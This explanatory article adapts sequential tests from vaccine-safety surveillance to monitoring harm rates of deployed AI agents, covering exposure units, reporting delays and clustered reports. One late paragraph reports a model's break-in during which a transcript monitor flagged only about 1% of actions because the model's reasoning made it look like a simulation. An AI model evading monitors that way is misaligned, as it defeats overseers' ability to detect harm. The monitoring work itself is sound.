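If a version lasts seven weeks, nobody can complete a 90-day window with it. A harm-rate test can still use the shorter exposure, but there may be too little of it to detect a raised harm rate. The fictional money-transfer agent, with 100,000 daily users, would accumulate 4.9 million user-days in seven weeks. If its harm rate were double the acceptable rate, the alarm-only test would have about a 39% chance of signalling in that time.

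Carrying exposure over from one version to the next would give the test more data. It would not cause extra false alarms as long as every version's true rate was at or below the acceptable one, because the proof holds even if the software changes. The drawback is that good behaviour by earlier versions can delay the detection of an excess in a later one. In the earlier money-transfer example, 10 million user-days of good behaviour doubled the time needed to detect an excess, to about 15.7 million user-days.

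Fresh tests instead increase the chance of at least one false alarm, to as much as 19% for four versions tested at 5% each. The company could keep the total below 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second and so on. Each halving doubles the alarm threshold and adds about 1.8 million user-days to the average time needed to detect a doubled rate. By the fourth version, the average would be 14.9 million user-days, nearly as long as if the company had carried over the 10 million user-days.

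A sensible rule is to start a new record whenever a change could plausibly affect the monitored harm, such as a new model, wider permissions or a different safety filter. A price cut or a new colour scheme doesn't require one. Similar test scores are not a good reason to carry exposure over to the new record. Artificial Analysis gave Neon 61 points for general ability and its sibling Gemini 4 Carbon 60, but these scores don't show that the two delete files or misdirect payments equally often.

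The company could also run a second test on the whole service, which would accumulate evidence about faults that persist from version to version. If each test had a false-alarm probability of 2.5%, the probability of a false alarm in either test would stay within 5%. Both thresholds would rise from 20 to 40, and a fresh test would need an average of 9.6 million user-days to detect a doubled rate.

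Even when a version gets a new record, its users may not count as new. In the file-agent example, the acceptable rate was 2 per 10,000 user-days in a user's first month and 0.8 afterwards. If the first month is riskier because people are still learning to supervise the agent, experienced users keep the lower rate after an update, but if the cause is undiscovered faults in the software, the higher rate applies for a month after every update. Before releasing an update, the company needs to decide which explanation applies, because the expected number of harm events among 1,000 experienced users in the 30 days after the update is 2.4 in the first case and 6 in the second.

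## How can the test run when the normal rate and the size of the excess are uncertain?

The tests described so far require fixing an acceptable harm rate and an excessive one before monitoring starts. Vaccine researchers are often unsure of both. In 1990 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and four health plans set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination records to later diagnoses. When its researchers began building a weekly monitoring system, they chose Wald's SPRT and soon had trouble with both rates.

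Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes their first test of a new combination vaccine for children. They had little evidence about how large an excess to look for, so they tested for both a 20% increase in risk and a doubling. The test for a doubling raised an alarm, while the test for a 20% increase accepted the hypothesis of no excess.

Davis explains the conflict by imagining a vaccine that raises risk by 20%. A test for a 20% increase will tend to find the excess, while a test for a doubling will tend to accept that there is none. Wald's test does have this weakness, but Davis reports the reverse conflict, in which the test for the larger increase found an excess and the test for the smaller one accepted that there was none. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, those two verdicts can't come from the same data at the same moment, though they could come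 at different times. With Wald's boundaries for 5% and 10% errors, six events against one expected would make the test for a doubling signal an excess. The test for a 20% increase needs far more data, so it would continue and could later accept "no excess" at 42 events against 50 expected.

### Letting the data choose the excess

Suppose the money-transfer agent has caused 12 harm events in 5 million user-days, when the acceptable rate predicts 5. The log likelihood ratio depends on the excess that the company chose to test for:

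| Excessive rate, as a multiple of the acceptable rate | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 3.32 |
| 2.4 | 3.51 |
| 4 | 1.64 |
| 10 | −17.4 |

The alarm-only test signals at 3.0. A company testing for a doubling would therefore have received an alarm, while one testing for a fourfold increase would not have received one yet. A company testing for a tenfold increase would seem to have overwhelming evidence of safety, because a tenfold rate predicts 50 events and only 12 occurred.

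Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the Datalink project, solved this problem with the *maximized SPRT*, or MaxSPRT, which he and five colleagues published in full in 2011. It uses whichever excess fits the data best. Write $D$ for the number of harm events and $\mu$ for the number expected at the acceptable rate. The best-fitting multiple is $D/\mu$, here 2.4, and putting it into the formula for the log ratio gives

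$$\text{LLR} = D\ln\frac{D}{\mu} - (D-\mu)$$

If $D$ is no larger than $\mu$, the statistic is zero, since the test is only for excesses. For 12 events against 5 expected, the statistic is 10.51 − 7 = 3.51, the highest value in the table.

### A maximum length and a minimum count

The threshold of 3.0 is too low for this statistic. That threshold is valid only if the likelihood ratio averages 1 for a harmless system, and picking the best-fitting rate separately for each outcome pushes the average above 1. Without a time limit, the statistic would eventually cross any fixed threshold, even for a harmless system.

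The company therefore has to set a maximum length, $T$, before it starts. The unit is the number of harm events expected at the acceptable rate, so for the money-transfer agent $T = 20$ means 20 million user-days. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give exact critical values for a false-alarm probability of 5%:

| Maximum length $T$ | Critical value | Critical value if an alarm needs at least 3 events |
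|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.468 | 3.064 |
| 12 | 3.512 | 3.125 |
| 20 | 3.628 | 3.288 |
| 100 | 3.952 | 3.712 |
| 1,000 | 4.325 | 4.160 |

With 12 events against 5 expected, the statistic is 3.506. That is enough for an alarm if the company planned to monitor for 10 expected events, but just short if it planned for 12.

The last column deals with a different weakness. With $T = 20$ and no minimum count, a single misdirected payment would set off the alarm if it came within the first 9,900 user-days. With 100,000 daily users, that is less than two and a half hours after launch. Datalink researchers had sometimes required two or three events as an ad hoc rule, which made the test stricter than it needed to be. Kulldorff and Silva lowered the critical value to compensate, and found that a minimum count can improve both power and speed. These are their results for $T = 20$, converted to the money-transfer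 agent:

| Minimum events | Power if the rate doubles | Average exposure at alarm, doubled rate (million user-days) | Average exposure at alarm, tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 6.96 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 6.62 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 6.57 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 6.96 | 1.00 |

They recommend a minimum of three to six. Monitoring must still begin with the first users, because the first three could all suffer harm.

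The MaxSPRT doesn't require the size of the excess to be specified in advance, and this delays detection only a little. If the true rate is four times the acceptable one, the MaxSPRT with no minimum count signals after an average of 1.4 million user-days. Ignoring overshoot, the alarm-only SPRT took about 1.2 million user-days when designed for a fourfold increase and 1.7 million when designed for a doubling.

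The test needs a long plan to detect small excesses reliably. With $T = 20$, it detects a 50% increase only 45% of the time, but with $T = 100$ it does so 98% of the time, after an average of 30 million user-days. Kulldorff and Silva argue that a long plan is practical for marketed products, because a surveillance system that is already running can cheaply continue for another year. However, a longer plan raises the threshold from the start, which delays the detection of larger excesses too.

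### Averaging over possible excesses

The critical value of a MaxSPRT allows only for the planned length $T$, so the company can't extend the test just because the results look interesting. If a rollout has no natural end, a *mixture* of likelihood ratios is more convenient. The company lists several possible excesses, gives each a weight in advance, and takes the weighted average of their likelihood ratios. Like any single ratio, this average is a martingale, so the threshold of 20 (3.0 on the log scale) remains valid however long the company monitors.

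Suppose the test gives equal weight to 1.5, 2 and 4 times the acceptable rate. If 12 events occur when 5 were expected, the likelihood ratios are 10.7, 27.6 and 5.1. Their average, 14.5, is too low for an alarm. A thirteenth event immediately afterward would raise it to 30.6. The average of three ratios is always at least a third of the largest, so including two wrong guesses can at most triple the evidence needed.

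The weights can also cover a continuous range. Lindon and Kallus's formula, for example, averages over all positive rates to give the interval for deployment C. The MaxSPRT is a reasonable choice for a company that knows when monitoring will end, but the mixture is safer for an open-ended rollout because it doesn't require guessing $T$.

### When the background rate is only an estimate

Both methods still treat $\mu$ as known. In vaccine surveillance, $\mu$ comes from a *background rate*, the rate of the same harm expected without the vaccine, which researchers usually estimate from earlier medical records. Suling and Pigeot warn that putting such an estimate into the formula ignores its uncertainty. The same problem arises when human crash rates are used as a benchmark for self-driving cars.

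If the true background rate is 1.5 times the estimate, a harmless product looks exactly like one that raises risk by 50%, so by the power figures above, the test with $T = 20$ will raise a false alarm 45% of the time. Errors this large are common when the historical data are thin. If the true rate produces 15 events on average in the historical period, there is a 12% chance of seeing 10 or fewer, which would make the true rate at least 1.5 times the estimate.

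The *conditional MaxSPRT*, which Li and Kulldorff introduced in 2010, counts the historical data as random too. Suppose there were $c$ events in historical exposure $T_h$ and $D$ events in exposure $T_s$ since launch. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the common rate is $\hat\lambda = (c+D)/(T_h+T_s)$. The statistic compares this single rate with separate rates for the two periods:

$$\text{LLR} = c\,\ln\frac{c/T_h}{\hat\lambda} + D\,\ln\frac{D/T_s}{\hat\lambda}$$

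Again, it is zero unless the rate since launch is the higher one. Here are the results for 12 events when the historical rate predicts 5:

| Historical events | Historical exposure, as a multiple of exposure since launch | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.08 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.08 |
| 500 | 100 | 3.46 |
| Rate known exactly | – | 3.51 |

With only 10 historical events, much of the apparent excess could come from an unusually low count before launch. The conditional test has its own critical values, which *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) derives exactly, while also showing how to adjust for characteristics such as age. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, prefer the conditional test when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group under surveillance. A company launching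 a new kind of AI agent will rarely have a historical group that large.

### Concurrent controls

The alternative is to compare users with other people over the same period. If the two groups are equally at risk, the share of harm events that falls in the exposed group depends only on exposure, so the background rate cancels out. Let $z$ be the control group's exposure divided by the exposed group's. If the product multiplies the risk by $R$, each event comes from the exposed group with probability

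$$p = \frac{R}{R+z}$$

If there is no excess, $R$ is 1 and $p$ is $1/(1+z)$. The number of exposed cases among all cases then has a binomial distribution, and the analyst can maximize over $R$ as before.

Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, ran this test alongside the historical one on a new meningitis vaccine for adolescents. They matched each vaccination with a routine check-up at which the patient did not receive that vaccine, so $z$ was 1. The critical value for facial paralysis was 2.89. By week 14 there had been three cases after vaccination and none after check-ups, which gave a statistic of 2.08. In week 16, one case after a check-up lowered the statistic to 0.52. If that case and the next had both followed vaccination, the statistic would have reached 3.47 and the test would have signalled. By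 week 106, after about 120,000 doses, there had been five cases after vaccination and six after check-ups, and no outcome had produced a signal.

A drawback of concurrent controls is that they add random variation of their own. For low platelet counts, two cases by week 12 would have triggered the historical test, while the matched test would have needed at least four cases after vaccination and none among the controls. Strict matching on age, sex, health plan and week would also have left about half the vaccinations without a control, so Lieu and colleagues accepted looser matches.

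The two groups don't need equal exposure, as long as $z$ is right. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) shows this in the design of REST, a trial that gave about 70,000 infants either a new vaccine or a placebo. An earlier rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, had left the US market in 1999 because of intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. A safety board plotted each case of intussusception in REST against two boundaries as the case arose.

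The first boundary covered the 42 days after any dose. Exposure was the same in both groups, so $p$ was 0.5. The second covered vaccine cases from only the first 7 days after a dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous, but placebo cases from the whole 42 days, because discarding some of them would have reduced power. Over three doses, the planners assumed 21 days of vaccine exposure and 102 days of placebo exposure. They counted only 30 days after each of the first two doses for placebo, because some countries gave the next dose that soon. The correct $p$ is therefore 21/(21 + 102), or 0.171.

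The board's guideline was to consider stopping when the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was entirely above 1. With no placebo cases, the 42-day boundary requires six cases among vaccinated infants, since $0.5^6$ is 1.6%, which is below the 2.5% limit. The 7-day boundary requires only three, since $0.171^3$ is 0.5%. Without the correction for exposure, it would also have required six.

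Neither boundary accounted for repeated looks at the data. But the planners expected only about eight cases in 60,000 infants, and in their simulations the trial stopped early just 6% of the time with a harmless vaccine, compared with 85% to 91% of the time with a vaccine that had RotaShield's risks.

The same formula works for a staged software release. If the old and new versions of an agent are equally risky and the new one has one-ninth as much exposure as the old one, each harm event has a 10% chance of coming from the new version.

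### Background rates that move

Historical comparisons remain the usual choice. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), Pfizer researchers reviewed 18 vaccine studies and found that 78% used historical rates and 44% used concurrent controls, with some using both. Allowing for random error in the historical rate doesn't help if the true rate has since changed.

Datalink researchers met this problem in a proof-of-concept study that replayed old data as if they were arriving weekly. Earlier trials had led them to expect fewer seizures after the newer, acellular whooping cough vaccine than after the whole-cell vaccine, but the replay showed the opposite. According to Davis, recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because the health plans had become better at collecting data. The newer vaccine looked worse because children received it later. When the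 researchers controlled for the trend, they found the expected advantage. A company that improves its logging between two versions of an AI agent could make the same mistake.

A more recent example is *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024), in which Hu, Shoaibi and colleagues tested 15 outcomes every month among 4.1 million vaccinated US children in three insurance databases. They set the false-alarm probability at 1% for each test because they ran so many, and required at least three cases before testing began. The tests found signals for two outcomes: inflammation of the heart or its lining in 12- to 17-year-olds after the Pfizer vaccine, and seizures in children aged 2 to 4 after the Pfizer vaccine and 2 to 5 after the Moderna vaccine.

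The heart signal matched what other studies had already found. The seizure signal was new, so Hu and colleagues checked for duplicate claims, looked at when the cases occurred, and repeated the test with other background rates. Of the 72 cases, 32% fell on the day of vaccination or the day after, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread over the eight-day window, so there was little sign of clustering. The signal depended heavily on the background rate. The original test used the rate from 2020, when children caught fewer infections and families avoided hospitals. The 2022 rate was 2.2 to 2.4 times as high, and with it the signal disappeared in all three databases. With the 2019 rate, it remained only for Moderna's vaccine.

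Hu and colleagues generally chose the lower of the available rates so that the test would be less likely to miss a real excess. This choice is defensible for a screening test if someone follows up the signals, but underestimating the normal rate by a factor of 2.2 makes a harmless vaccine appear to more than double the risk. Only a third of the studies in Gandhi and colleagues' review included a rigorous follow-up of the signals.

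Follow-up can also confirm a signal. Datalink monitoring showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Further analyses confirmed the increase, and the CDC changed its advice to recommend separate injections for the first dose in young children.

### Measuring the bias that remains

More data reduce the random error in a comparison but not the *systematic error*, which is bias from causes such as differences between the groups or changes in diagnosis. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured this bias with *negative controls*, outcomes that a vaccine almost certainly can't cause, so that any alarm is presumably false. They chose 93 of these for the 2009 swine flu vaccine, including bruised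 toes and hepatitis C, and tested each one monthly for nine months.

| Method | False alarms, historical comparison | False alarms, each person compared with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| MaxSPRT and calibration | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Schuemie and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%. Their historical comparison produced more than three times that rate, even after they adjusted for age and sex and corrected for repeated looks at the data. Comparing each person's weeks after vaccination with that person's other weeks removed most of the bias, because lasting differences between people cancel out.

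The correction in the last two rows is called *empirical calibration*. The analyst estimates the apparent effect on each negative control on a log scale and fits a normal distribution to the errors. The analyst then finds the critical value by simulating harmless products many times, multiplying the expected count in each simulation by an error drawn from that distribution.

For a single look, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the errors average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a new harm has an estimated relative risk of 1.5, which is 0.405 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.1. Ignoring bias, the estimate is four standard errors above zero. After calibration it is

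$$\frac{0.405-0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.1^2}} = 0.92$$

standard errors above what bias alone would produce, which is no cause for alarm. With unlimited data the figure would rise only to 1.03, so a longer study of the same design would never settle the matter.

Calibration assumes that the bias for the harm of interest resembles the bias for the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues admit that this is "a leap of faith", but consider it a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. Calibration also makes the test miss more real harms when bias is present. For the file-managing agent, suitable controls might be hardware faults or forgotten passwords. The agent can't cause these, but reports of them would also rise if customers began to report more. Researchers typically use 50 to 100 controls, and a company might struggle to find that many.

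### Late reports

One way to handle reporting delays is to wait before analyzing events. Gandhi and colleagues report that some Datalink studies left 12 weeks between an event and its analysis, which makes the data more complete but delays every alarm. The other way is to reduce the expected count to the number of events that should have been reported by now.

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, took the second approach with records for more than 43 million vaccinated people. For each month of exposure, they multiplied the expected number of cases by the proportion that past experience suggested would have reached the database. The same adjustment can change the result for the file-managing agent. Deployment C had six harm events by 1 July against three expected, which gives a MaxSPRT statistic of 1.2.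 If the company normally hears of only half its deletions that soon, the six events should be compared with 1.5 expected, and the statistic rises to 3.8, enough for an alarm with $T = 20$. But if publicity makes customers report faster than before, the adjustment will create false alarms. It also doesn't account for harms that nobody ever reports.

Jeong and colleagues ran their monthly tests in retrospect, using at each step only the records that had arrived by then. The tests first signalled for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on 30 September 2021, in people aged 18 to 39 who had received mRNA vaccines. South Korea's disease control agency recognised the link more than five months later, on 14 March 2022. The tests signalled for severe allergic reactions in April 2021, though the agency had accepted that link from the outset. They did not signal for heart attacks or for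 the negative control, an inflammation of the colon.

The five-month lead is probably a best case. Korean insurance claims can take three months or more to become available for research, and reports from abroad had already made doctors more alert to myocarditis, which may have raised the number of diagnoses. Two of the allergic-reaction signals disappeared when Jeong and colleagues allowed for seasonal changes in the background rate. They also tested many combinations of age, dose and vaccine type, each at the 5% significance level, without correcting for multiple testing, and some signals were based on two cases.

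### Records that change after a check

Jeong and colleagues updated old records at each monthly test, so some cases that had counted as new could later turn out to be old conditions. Most sequential methods assume that this doesn't happen. Silva and Maro call this the anchoring assumption, and show how it fails in tests that use *alpha spending*, a plan for rationing the false-alarm allowance across looks. (The halving of the allowance for successive versions of the money-transfer agent was a simple plan of this kind.)

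In one example, researchers compare the 28 days after vaccination with the following 56 days in the same people. If the vaccine is harmless, each event has a one-third chance of falling in the first period. The plan allows two looks and a total false-alarm probability of 5%, of which the first look may use up to 2.5%. If four events have occurred by the first look, an alarm requires all four to be in the first period, which has a probability of 1/81, or 1.2%, for a harmless vaccine. If there is no alarm and three more events occur before the second look, an alarm requires at least five of the seven to be in the first period, which brings the total false-alarm probability to 4.9%.

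Suppose all four events were recorded in the first period and the alarm sounded, but a later check shows that one belonged in the second. If the vaccine were harmless, at least three of four events would fall in the first period 11% of the time, more than twice the false-alarm probability allowed for the whole study. AI incident records can change in the same way, for example if a user turns out to have approved a deletion that first looked unauthorised.

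Some researchers freeze the data as they stood at each look, even when those data later prove wrong, and others restart the spending plan from zero. Silva and Maro consider neither satisfactory. In their *robust alpha spending*, the analyst states in advance how many events might later drop out and raises the thresholds accordingly. In a historical comparison, the analyst need not allow for events that arrive late, because adding them at the next look causes no extra false alarms.

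They simulated Poisson tests with a 5% target:

| Events that later dropped out | False alarms, no allowance | False alarms, correct allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 4.7% |

This protection lengthens the wait for an alarm. When the true risk had doubled and there were no errors, allowing for three errors increased the average wait by 46%. That delay could be too long for very rare harms, where each additional event may take months to arrive and means another person is hurt. Silva and Maro suggest setting the allowance by extracting the same period's data repeatedly as the records settle and counting how many events change. A company could do this with its incident logs before the first launch it intends to monitor.

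## How does exposure to an AI system differ from follow-up in a trial?

A harm rate divides incidents by exposure, so even a perfectly accurate incident log supplies only the numerator. In a drug trial the denominator is fairly simple, because a day of follow-up means much the same for every patient on the same dose. A day's use of an AI agent can range from a single question to ten hours of unsupervised work on a company's files. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that exposure is therefore part of what an evaluation measures, not a correction to add afterwards.

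### Choosing a unit

A useful check on any unit is whether doubling it would double the opportunity for the harm. None of the common units passes for every harm. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.)

| Unit | Works when | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | A single answer can do the harm | Some conversations run to thousands of messages |
| User-days | People use the system about equally each day | One person asks a question a day and another runs agents all night |
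| Tokens | The harm depends on the amount of text, as with copied passages | A new model reasons at greater length about the same request |
| Agent-hours | The agent is at risk whenever it runs, for example from malicious web pages | A faster agent does more in each hour |
| Completed tasks | Each task has one risky step, such as a payment | The harm itself stops tasks from finishing |

If exposure is measured in completed tasks, some harms add an event but no exposure. For example, an agent that deletes the files it was working on may never finish the task. Counting the tasks that users start avoids this.

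The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose two fictional file-managing agents, X and Y, have these records:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events | 20 | 36 |
| Agent-hours | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks started | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Harm events per 10,000 agent-hours | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Harm events per 10,000 tasks | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Y causes nearly twice as many deletions per agent-hour as X but fewer per task, because it works three times as fast. If the company had set the acceptable rate at 2 per 10,000 agent-hours, the log ratio for a doubled rate would be 5.0 for Y, above the alarm-only threshold of 3.0. With an acceptable rate of 1 per 10,000 tasks, the log ratio would be −35. Tasks are the better unit for a customer with a fixed amount of work, since X would cause about 60 deletions doing the same work in which Y caused 36. Agent-hours would be better if the danger came from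 outsiders who can hijack an agent whenever it is online.

Combining several units doesn't solve the problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) builds a usage index from active users, tokens and spending on model access, and finds that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents. The index is good enough for a rough trend but not for a test, because a price cut lowers spending without removing any opportunity for harm. The incident index is even weaker because it doesn't separate near misses from actual harms.

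### Harms that build up

All the units in the table suit harms that a single output or action can cause. Some harms, such as unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, may take months of use to develop. OpenAI says that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, partly because the signs can be spread across many messages.

Suppose the hazard of such a harm starts at zero and rises by 0.001 per month for every month of use. After $T$ months, the expected number of harm events per user is about $0.001\,T^2/2$. We would expect 18 harm events if 1,000 people use the chatbot for six months, but only three if 6,000 people use it for one month. Both groups have 6,000 user-months of exposure, so a company that took its acceptable rate from the first group would think the second was six times as safe.

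The remedy is the same as for a riskier first month, but it requires knowing how the risk grows, and a new product has no long-term users from whom to estimate this.

### No natural window, and no typical user

The transplant trial monitored harms up to day 100 for medical reasons. Use of a chatbot or agent has no such endpoint, so any window is partly arbitrary. With the rising hazard above, a one-month window would include only 1 in 36 of the harms that occur in the first six months. A six-month window would include all of them if the system stayed in use that long, but a harm-rate test doesn't require choosing a window.

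An AI system can also harm the same user repeatedly. The file-agent company counts only each user's first deletion, which keeps the events nearly independent but ignores later damage. If it counted every deletion, some users would contribute several because of how they had set up the agent. Write $m$ for the average number of harm events per user and $v$ for the variance of users' individual rates, as multiples of the average rate. The variance of the total count, divided by its mean, is then

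$$1 + v\,m$$

This ratio is 1 for an independent Poisson count. Over 181 days at the acceptable rate, $m$ is 0.018, so even large differences between users ($v=10$) raise the ratio only to 1.18. For a minor error that each user encounters twice on average, moderate differences ($v=1$) would raise it to 3. Repeated harms are therefore mainly a problem when the harm is common.

A few heavy users can distort the overall harm rate even when harm is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 customers run agents around the clock and supply half of all agent-hours. If those ten are experts with a harm rate of 0.2 per 10,000 agent-hours and the rest have a rate of 1.8, the overall rate is 1.0. This rate would pass the test, although 99% of customers face nearly twice that rate. If the ten experts then left, the measured rate would rise to 1.8 without any change in the software.

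Unequal use also makes the data less informative about customers in general. A standard measure of this is the square of total exposure divided by the sum of each customer's squared exposure. Here it is about 40, so the 1,000 customers are as informative about differences between customers as 40 with equal use. If the standard deviation of individual rates equals their average, the overall rate will typically be off by 16% because of which customers are heavy users, compared with 3% if everyone used the agent equally. Setting separate expected rates for heavy and light users would help.

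Samples of conversations have a similar problem, because one user can contribute several. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, and keeping only one per user left about 639,000. An analyst who treated the full million as independent would overstate the amount of evidence.

### One fault, many reports

In a trial, a bad reaction in one patient rarely causes one in another. Users of an AI system share its model, so an update can change the risk for all of them on the same day. A million user-days in the week after an update provide plenty of evidence about that update but very little about how often updates increase the risk.

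Suppose every fault produces exactly three reports, and faults arrive independently. If the expected number of reports is $\mu$, the number of faults has a Poisson distribution with mean and variance $\mu/3$. Tripling a count multiplies its variance by nine, so the number of reports has variance $9\times\mu/3 = 3\mu$, three times its mean.

In the SPRT for a doubled rate, each report doubles the likelihood ratio, so a fault that produces three reports multiplies it by eight instead of two. The ratio the company calculates is therefore the cube of the correct one, and it reaches the alarm threshold of 20 when the correct ratio is only 2.7. If the three reports arrive together, the false-alarm probability rises from 4.0% to 29%.

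The simplest solution is to count faults instead of reports and compare them with the expected number of faults. This brings the false-alarm probability back to 4.0%. But detecting a doubled rate then takes three times as much use as it would if every report were an independent event. Someone also has to decide which reports belong together, under a rule fixed in advance. A fault that harms 1,000 people counts the same as one that harms three, so the company still needs a separate record of total damage.

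Counts from public databases can depend heavily on how entries are grouped. Mengesha and colleagues searched an OECD collection of AI news for US chatbot cases involving suicide or self-harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that described no individual case, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

If nobody can trace reports to faults, the company can use a *robust variance*, which it estimates from how much the counts vary between blocks of data, such as separate deployments. If there are 24 reports when 12 were expected, the excess at a single look is 3.5 standard errors if the reports are independent, but 2.0 if the variance is three times the mean. The company can't work out this correction from the average number of reports per fault alone. The variance is three times the mean if every fault produces three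 reports, but 4.3 times the mean if half produce one and half produce five, even though the average is three in both cases. Estimating the variance well takes dozens of blocks, which a company won't have early in a rollout.

A *random effect* instead gives each deployment its own harm rate, drawn from a common distribution. If the standard deviation of these rates is 50% of their mean, the event count for a deployment with 10 expected events has a variance of 10 + 0.25 × 10², or 35, which is 3.5 times the mean. With 40 expected events, the variance is 440, or 11 times the mean. Longer monitoring of the same few deployments therefore can't average out the differences between them. The likelihood ratio can account for these differences, but this requires an estimate of the spread of rates, ideally from earlier launches.

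### Early users and attackers

Trials have entry criteria that usually stay the same throughout. Companies often give a new AI system first to people they trust or who know how to supervise it. Suppose skilled users of an agent have 0.5 harm events per 10,000 user-days and ordinary users have 1.5. In a pilot where skilled users account for 90% of use, the overall rate is 0.6. After public release, when they account for 20%, the rate is 1.3. If the test's acceptable rate was set from the pilot, the new rate is more than double it, although neither group's risk has changed.

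The company could calculate the expected count separately for each group, but a pilot provides little information about ordinary users. A pilot of 200,000 user-days would include only about three harm events among them. Choosing early users at random from the waiting list would make the pilot more representative, but it would also expose less experienced people to the system sooner.

Users also change their behaviour in response to the system. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, study an algorithm that predicts which hospital patients will need readmission. If doctors trust it, they arrange extra follow-up for the patients it marks as high-risk. Some of those patients then avoid readmission, which makes correct warnings look like errors. Feng and colleagues find that ignoring this effect can cause extra false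 alarms or reduce power. They also list biases that arise when doctors use the algorithm only for difficult cases, or outside the settings it was recommended for. With AI agents, growing trust could instead increase harm, because people who have stopped checking an agent's work are more likely to suffer from its mistakes and may also take longer to notice them.

Some users deliberately look for ways to misuse the system, and they get better at it. Suppose 20 attackers among 100,000 users each make 50 attempts a day to obtain something harmful, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, causing one harm event a day. If another 20 attackers join, the harm rate per user-day doubles while the number of users hardly changes. If instead someone publishes a method that works one time in 100, the rate rises tenfold. An alarm would be justified in both cases, but you can't tell from the rate per user-day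 whether there are more attackers or better methods. Attempts would be a more informative denominator, but attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. They found the data on cyberattacks and deepfake scams too poor to classify trends in either.

### Harms that nobody reports

Trial staff examine patients on a schedule and ask about side effects, whereas most AI harms enter the data only if a user complains or an automated monitor flags them. If users report a share $p$ of harm events and the true rate is $\lambda$, the company sees a rate of $p\lambda$. Suppose the true rate stays at 10 per 10,000 user-days while the reported share rises from 10% to 20%, perhaps after news coverage. The reported rate then rises from 1 to 2 per 10,000 user-days, just as it would if the true rate had doubled. A fall in the reported share from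 20% to 10% would hide a real doubling of the harm rate.

We can't separate the two explanations by collecting more reports, because the likelihood depends only on the product $p\lambda$. Abraham and colleagues use Google search trends in their model to help distinguish changes in risk from surges in attention. A more direct method is to audit a random sample of use and check what share of the harms in it had already been reported. The auditors would need to find about 70 harms to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 10% to 20% at the 5% significance level.

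Automated monitors don't necessarily catch a constant share of harms either. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic replayed a break-in by its model Claude Mythos 5 to a monitor that reads transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. The recorded harm rate could therefore change when a new model writes its reasoning differently, even if the model behaves just as badly.

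Some companies watch for indirect signs of trouble while they wait for confirmed outcomes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in confirming which were fraudulent. The indirect measures always detected a change in the mix of transactions, but they missed changes in which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions themselves looked the same. An SPRT on harm events therefore still needs confirmed harms.

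### What AI developers publish

The most detailed rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, a risk they call disempowerment potential. The range below for severe cases comes from Anthropic's summary of the study.

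| Numerator | Denominator | Rate | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's weekly users; messages | 0.07%; 0.01% | OpenAI's detection system |
| Indicators of suicidal planning or thoughts | Weekly users; messages | 0.15%; 0.05% | OpenAI's detection system |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Weekly users; messages | 0.15%; 0.03% | OpenAI's detection system |
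| Severe disempowerment potential | Claude.ai conversations | 0.01% to 0.1%, depending on the topic | Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations |

None of these is the kind of harm rate that an SPRT tests. OpenAI's figures mostly describe the state of its users, many of whom would have been in distress even if they had never used ChatGPT. The severe cases in *Who's in Charge?* are conversations that could lead to harm, and the study doesn't establish how many people were harmed.

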